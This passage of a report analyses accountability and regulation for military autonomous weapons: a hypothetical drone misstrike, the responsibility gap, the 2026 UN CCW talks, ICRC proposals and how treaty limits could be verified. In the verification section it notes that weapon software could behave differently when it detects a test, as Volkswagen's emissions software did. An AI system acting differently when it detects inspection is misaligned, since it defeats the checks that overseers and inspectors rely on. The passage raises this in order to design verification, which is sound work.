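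*State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* argues that the law of state responsibility suits military AI because states are the main structures within which people develop, regulate and use it. In the invented case, the deaths resulted from an untested update, the lack of a second review and a colonel's failure to ask about either. A claim against the state can cover all three failures without anyone having to show that one person was at fault for all of them.

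Someone still has to bring the claim. If the people in the van were citizens of the enemy state, its government could bring it. But they might have been citizens of the attacking state living under enemy occupation, in which case no other government would have been directly injured. Other states can nevertheless act when a country breaks an obligation it owes to the whole international community.

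### Changing one fact at a time

If the operator had read a warning about the tracker, seen several vans on the road and attacked anyway, the attack would have been reckless, meaning that the operator knowingly took an unjustified risk. Under Additional Protocol I, the war crime must be "wilful", which the International Committee of the Red Cross and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia both take to include recklessness. The Rome Statute, which the International Criminal Court (ICC) applies, is narrower. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reads the ICC's judgment in the Katanga case as excluding both recklessness and *dolus eventualis*, which means foreseeing and accepting a harmful result. Bo reports that lawyers still disagree about *dolus eventualis*. The same operator could therefore be convicted in a national court that applies the Protocol's standard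 but acquitted at the ICC.

The operator's awareness of the risk would also be hard to prove. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises an article by Bo, who finds that even *dolus eventualis* would often be too high a standard when people work with machines, partly because autonomy changes the conditions in which they think and decide. An operator who has seen 40 successful strikes may have read the warning without taking it seriously.

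Now suppose the operator knew nothing, but the colonel ignored reports that the tracker hit a civilian vehicle in 2 per cent of attacks on this road. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one such strike in $n$ attacks is $1 - 0.98^n$, which is 2 per cent for one attack, 64 per cent for 50 and 98 per cent for 200. Each operator can honestly expect to hit a truck, while a colonel who approves 200 attacks can be almost certain that at least one will hit civilians. SIPRI explains that virtual certainty about the result of an attack can count as intent. However, the colonel's lawyers would have a strong reply, because commanders of large campaigns usually know that some civilians will die, and the law forbids expected incidental harm only if it is excessive compared with the military advantage. The ignored reports would therefore be better evidence of negligence than of a war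 crime.

Responsibility is much clearer if the operator deliberately marked the van and the colonel had heard that this operator had attacked civilians before. The operator has then committed a war crime. The colonel "should have known" that another attack was likely and could be guilty of doing nothing about it. International criminal law deals much better with deliberate attacks than with a chain of careless decisions.

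If the link had stayed up, the operator might have had four seconds to see the van and cancel. An operator who wanted the civilians to die and did nothing would have the required intent, but a prosecutor would still have to show that failing to act counts as committing the crime. Additional Protocol I requires states to punish some failures to act by people who had a duty to act. The Rome Statute has no general rule on such failures because its negotiators could not agree on one. An operator who froze would lack intent, and four seconds might have been too short to react.

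Finally, suppose the developer's testers had found the fault before releasing the update. If the company didn't warn the government, it would lose the contractor defence. If it warned American officials and they ordered the update anyway because they wanted faster tracking, the defence would be much stronger, and more of the responsibility would move to the officials. Responsibility could also extend to the United States itself, since a state that knowingly helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible for its help.

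### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. Matthias argued that if a machine changes its own behaviour by learning, nobody may have enough control over it to deserve the blame.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He held that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths it causes. A programmer who has warned about a weapon's limits is not to blame for what it later chooses. It would be unfair to blame a commander for choices outside the commander's control, and pointless to punish a machine that cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

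These arguments fit the invented drone only partly. Its tracker does not learn during flight, and the developer could have found the fault by comparing the two versions. A war crime requires intent, so nobody is guilty of one, but someone may still be to blame. Matthias's argument would be stronger if the tracker retrained itself between missions. Even then, as Blycha and colleagues point out, unpredictable behaviour is a known risk of such systems, so it doesn't excuse the person who deploys one.

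The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about a different injustice, and in 2019 she described operators of automated systems as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas these operators absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation. The army in the invented case could announce within a day that an operator had hit the wrong vehicle. The operator was the last person to touch the controls and is easy to identify, while engineers might take months to discover the effect of the update.

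Sparrow's problem and Elish's can occur in the same case. A criminal court might acquit everyone while the army dismisses the operator and keeps buying from the developer. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* suggests that responsibility might be harder to divide when a person and a machine make a decision together. This would apply to the drone, because its operator chose the truck but its tracker in effect selected the van.

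One reply to Sparrow is that commanders are responsible because they decide to deploy the weapon. The political scientist Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that military hierarchies already divide responsibility among the people who give orders, set limits and carry out missions, and that they can do so for autonomous weapons too. This argument is convincing if the colonel knows how often the tracker fails and accepts the risk. It is less convincing if the developer has changed the failure rate without telling anyone. The colonel's responsibility then depends on whether it was reasonable to trust the update, and the company bears some of the blame.

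In another reply, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a person of sufficiently high standing could agree in advance to answer for a robot's actions, even without any other causal link to them. A general who signed such an agreement would have a strong reason to demand better tests. But punishing the general for a fault that nobody could have found would be a formality, or even another kind of scapegoating.

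An institution that accepts responsibility for compensation is easier to defend. A state could promise to pay the families of civilians its drones kill by mistake, without requiring proof of fault. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* objects that even a successful legal case might neither deter future harm nor give victims retributive justice. The objection is good when someone has been reckless, because a government can treat compensation as a routine cost. It has less force in a true accident, where nobody deserves punishment but the families still need money.

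### The records an investigator would need

The answers to many of these questions depend on records that the drone or its control station would have to keep.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Software version and settings | Whether the drone had the update, and whether the reviewers had approved that version |
| Video and tracker data | What was in the picture, and when the tracker switched to the van |
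| Operator's inputs | Which object the operator marked, and whether they tried to cancel |
| Link state | When the operator lost the ability to cancel |

An investigator would also need the warnings the operator and the colonel had received. Even complete data from the drone might not explain the switch, since a trained model does not show how it reached its result. Engineers could partly make up for this by recreating the scene many times with the same software. If the updated tracker switched in 30 of 100 attempts and the old one in 2, the update would be the likely cause, though this wouldn't prove what happened on that road.

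Governments have argued that autonomous weapons could make investigations easier, because computers can record far more than soldiers remember. That is plausible for a large aircraft that returns to base, but a cheap attack drone loses its records when it explodes. In this case, the drone could not have sent them back first, because the tracker switched after the link had dropped. A crash-proof recorder would add weight and cost to a machine the army intends to use once, and would usually land in enemy territory.

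The control station survives, however. It could save the software version and settings before launch, then every operator input, the last picture received and the moment the link failed. These records would cost little, and in the invented case they would show that the operator had marked a truck and could not have cancelled the strike. They would not show the switch, which someone might see only if a second drone was filming.

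The army would still control the evidence. SIPRI reports that there are no universal guidelines for how states should investigate possible violations, and that states rarely share details of their investigations. Outside investigators usually depend on the state's cooperation unless the UN Security Council gives them binding authority. An army that keeps poor records can therefore benefit from the lack of proof. States could remove that advantage by agreeing that if an army cannot produce the control station's records after a drone kills civilians, it must compensate the families as if the strike had been unlawful.

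## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, so a court judging the strike on the van would have to apply rules that states wrote with human decisions in mind. Governments have discussed new rules in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). On 21 November 2026 they agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons within two years, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

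### How the convention works

States adopted the CCW in 1980 to ban or restrict conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The convention is a framework whose protocols contain the detailed rules. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers among the weapons the protocols cover. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want another protocol.

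The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. This helps keep the main military powers in the talks, but it makes agreement slow. The convention has produced no new law regulating a weapon in 30 years, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which summarises a report in The Guardian. That excludes a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions. States that wanted to ban cluster munitions made their own treaty outside the convention in 2008.

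Some states might also negotiate a separate treaty on autonomous weapons outside the convention. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the convention's expert group, mentioned this risk in March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. A separate treaty could have stricter rules because its supporters would not need Russia's consent, but it would bind only the states that joined. South Africa, South Korea and India warned in September against splitting the work between forums.

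### The decision of 21 November

When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. The objection blocked the agenda, and delegates did much of the week's work in closed informal meetings. They finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules and finishing them within a year. Campaigners wanted the same timetable, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that the United States proposed five years, while France sought support for a mixture of binding and non-binding rules. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to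 regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries favoured binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

Several governments' positions are unclear. РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, another summary of The Guardian's reporting, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding deal. But France had told a preparatory meeting in September that it could accept a negotiating mandate. The same summary lists China as willing to support a new protocol, although China had abstained in a vote on the subject a month earlier.

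The last dispute was over the word "negotiate". Conference president Julien Thöni said some countries had objected to it and accepted "elaborate" instead, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The expert group will now draft an instrument and can recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reports.

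The consensus rule matters more than the change of verb, because it would have let Russia block the final text in 2028 even if the mandate had been to negotiate a treaty. But such a mandate would have settled the purpose of the talks in advance. Without it, delegates may spend much of the two years arguing over whether they are writing a law or a set of recommendations.

### The vote in New York

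In October 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports 163 votes in favour, five against and nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

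The resolution passed because the committee decides by majority. It is a recommendation, so it does not require any state to start negotiating. The committee also cannot give orders to the CCW, whose own parties make its decisions. A negotiating mandate would have assigned the work to a particular body, with a purpose and a timetable.

The full UN General Assembly can set up its own negotiations by majority vote. It did so in 2016 for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in the same way could also fail to attract the states that have the weapons.

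### Prohibit some weapons, regulate the rest

The expert group's two-tier proposal would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and regulate the others. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December, shows how this would work.

The prohibited tier covers weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or are otherwise impossible to use lawfully. It also covers any use in which people cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as the law requires. A drone that searched a whole province for a week and attacked anything resembling a truck would fall into this tier.

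For other autonomous weapons, the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They should ensure that the software cannot significantly change its mission without a person, and that the weapon can be switched off in time or disables itself. They should also review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon finds and attacks targets.

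Most of the first tier restates existing law. The second contains more new material, but its main measures use "should" rather than "must". Delegates removed some of the detail when they finished the text in September 2026. According to РБК-Україна, the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours editing it and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

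The final text also refers to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had asked negotiators to put "human" before both nouns, because the shorter phrase could allow control by software. France nevertheless said the text confirms human control over these systems.

The group made progress on definitions. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch recorded that the group's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of what its designers intended. The American directive classifies systems by their intended use, so a drone with an unused target-selection mode could be an autonomous weapon under the group's description, while a Pentagon office could argue that it is exempt from review.

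### The two bans the Red Cross wants

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are aimed at people and unpredictable ones, whose effects the user cannot adequately foresee. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the ICRC compared autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is distinct and predictable.

ICRC (2026) argues that commanders must ensure that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. They have to allow for foreseeable changes, such as families returning to a village an hour after launch. The ICRC concludes that commanders can make this judgement only if strict limits reduce the number of possible outcomes.

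The proposed ban on targeting people would cover any autonomous weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose stored target description represents people. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of unlawful killing. A soldier can become an unlawful target within seconds by surrendering or collapsing from a wound. The ICRC also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire these weapons.

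The ban would still let an army shoot enemy soldiers with a remotely operated gun, like the one on the Ukrainian robot at the road junction. But if the radio link failed, the gun would have to stop firing, even during an infantry assault. Armies that expect heavy jamming will regard this as a serious drawback.

The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, then lose that status before the drone arrives, which is much less likely to happen with a tank. In Ukraine, however, pickups carry many of the supplies, so this rule would stop autonomous weapons from searching for some of the enemy's most important vehicles.

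### Why some states resist a treaty

Russia told the September meeting that international law already applies fully to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It accepts human control but wants each state to decide its form. The United States wants more work on how existing rules apply, including when states should review a modified system, according to the United Nations transcript.

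Existing law covers autonomous weapons, but states disagree about what it requires. Attackers must aim at a "specific military objective", and SIPRI (2023) describes a dispute over whether that can be a whole class of targets, such as all tanks of one model. The United States and Switzerland also take different positions on malfunctions. A protocol could settle these questions without changing the law's basic principles.

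Another argument is that it is too early to fix definitions. India pointed out in September that the technology is still developing rapidly, and wants to protect legitimate research and avoid stigmatising it. Lawyers still disagree about basic terms. Sari (2026) traces the expert group's debate over broad and narrow meanings of "identify" and "select", and argues for focusing on which tasks the operator and the system each perform. September's agreement on a working definition weakens the case for waiting, though states can still revise it.

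Some governments also think autonomous weapons could spare civilians. Russia sees large advantages in them for this reason, and the United States has argued that better sensors and software could reduce mistaken attacks. A 2025 General Assembly resolution acknowledges that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances. If a guided drone would hit the intended truck and an artillery shell would hit the house next door, banning the drone could lead to more deaths. This is a good argument against banning all autonomous weapons, but the two-tier proposal would allow those that can meet the law's requirements.

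Finally, governments fear that rivals will cheat. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Countries Take Small Steps Toward Limiting Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, David van Weel, a NATO official, gave the example of a drone swarm attack and argued that "you need AI in that case in order to be able to counter AI". Like the Pentagon's argument about speed, this argument is strongest for defence against drones, which even the ICRC's proposals would permit, since an attack drone is a military object by nature. But a state that follows the rules may still lose an advantage to one that breaks them, so verification remains an open question.

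### A survey in nine countries

Public opinion in nine countries or territories is closest to the ICRC's position in cases where software kills without human approval. In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States for *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026).

Respondents rated six uses of military AI, three lethal and three non-lethal. Each set of three included software that advised people, software that acted with a person in the loop, and software that acted by itself. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support everywhere.

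People who saw AI as beneficial and people with hawkish views on foreign policy were both much more likely to support military uses of AI. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for fully autonomous lethal force. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may consider military AI strategically necessary. The survey measured support for uses of AI, so it does not show how many people would want a treaty that their country's rivals might break.

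### The draft rules on a portable kit

The same autonomy kit could fall into every category of the proposal, depending on its software and host machine.

| What the kit does | Expert group's two tiers | With the ICRC's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Drives a supply truck | Not covered | Not covered |
| Follows a vehicle the pilot marked and cannot choose targets itself | Not covered | Not covered |
| Searches two square kilometres for tanks for 20 minutes, then strikes once | Regulated | Regulated |
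| Makes the same search for pickups carrying ammunition | Regulated | Ruled out |
| Searches for soldiers on foot | Regulated, or prohibited if its effects cannot be limited | Prohibited |
| Attacks any vehicle it finds until the battery runs out | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A software update could move a drone from the second row to the last without changing its appearance. The phrase "is capable of" covers functions that are installed but switched off, but it is less clear whether it covers functions the owner could download later. If it did, almost any armed drone with a camera and a good computer might count as an autonomous weapon, so the installed software is a more sensible test.

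Reviewing updates is therefore especially important for portable systems. But France listed reviews of modified systems among the elements missing from the September text, and the United States said the group had run out of time to agree on them. Negotiators could agree on such reviews in the next two years of talks, even if the final instrument is not binding.

### Can software enforce the limits?

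A time limit is the easiest to program. The drone starts a clock at launch and disables its warhead after 20 minutes, with or without a radio link.

Limiting the number of strikes is simple for a drone that explodes on impact, since it can strike only once. Limiting a swarm's strikes is harder. If ten drones lose contact with one another, none can detect how many targets the others have hit, so a commander who wants no more than three strikes would have to arm only three drones before launch.

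An area limit depends on how accurately the drone can estimate its position. If it navigates without satellite signals and its position error is 2 per cent of the distance flown, it could be 200 metres off after ten kilometres. To be sure of staying inside a square one kilometre wide, it would have to keep its estimated position at least 200 metres from each edge. That leaves a square 600 metres wide, or 36 per cent of the permitted area.

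A limit on target type is the least reliable because the software has to recognise the target. If it misidentifies 1 per cent of civilian vehicles as tanks, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 5 per cent after five civilian vehicles, 26 per cent after 30 and 95 per cent after 300. Limits on area and time lower the danger without better software because the drone meets fewer civilian vehicles. To satisfy the ICRC's demand that every possible strike be lawful, commanders would also have to choose places where civilians were very unlikely to appear.

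### Can outsiders check?

Arms inspectors have had the most success with large objects they can count. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each side's inspectors could watch the other destroy its missiles. The first stage of one permitted Soviet missile looked much like that of a banned one, so American inspectors outside the factory in Votkinsk used X-rays to tell them apart. The difference was physical, so the Soviet Union could not have changed it within minutes of the inspectors leaving.

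Software has no fixed physical shape, but inspectors could compare digital fingerprints, which are short codes produced from a program's files by a standard calculation. The code changes if anyone alters the files. A state could register the code of each approved version, and inspectors could check drones at random. If 1 per cent of 50,000 drones carried a different version, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

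This would work only if the drone's computer reported its files accurately, which might require a tamper-resistant chip. The owner could also install the prohibited version after the inspection. The same program can be lawful with a 20-minute limit but unlawful without one, so the fingerprint would have to include settings that commanders change before each flight.

A matching fingerprint would show only that the software was the registered version. Inspectors would need the code, the trained model or extensive tests to learn what the software does. Turkey said in September that nothing in the expert group's report should require states to share source code or training data. Ukrainian developers would have a practical reason to refuse, because they encrypt their programs to keep them from Russia.

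Inspectors could instead run tests without seeing the code. They might fly an unarmed drone past dummy tanks outside its permitted area and check that it ignores them. This could expose a crude violation, but software can behave differently when it detects a test. For years, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced emissions only when it detected laboratory conditions.

Hardware may be easier to inspect. The V2U's computer is much more powerful than the Shrike's guidance processor, so a treaty could limit the computing power of drones that states declare to be manually targeted. But processors are getting cheaper and more capable, and the same chips have civilian uses, so the limit would probably not work for long.

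Checking the records after a suspicious strike is more realistic. The control station's records would be harder to alter if the state had deposited sealed copies of the records and the station's software with a trusted body. Investigators could not rule out a secret version of the software, but the state would have to falsify several matching records to hide one. The December draft is much less demanding, asking states to investigate incidents through their own internal mechanisms and to exchange information about legal reviews voluntarily.

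A treaty can be useful even if verification is weak. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers has no inspection system either, but it gives military lawyers a clear reason to reject such a weapon. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could work the same way for governments that intend to comply. It would offer much less protection against a government willing to lie about an update.
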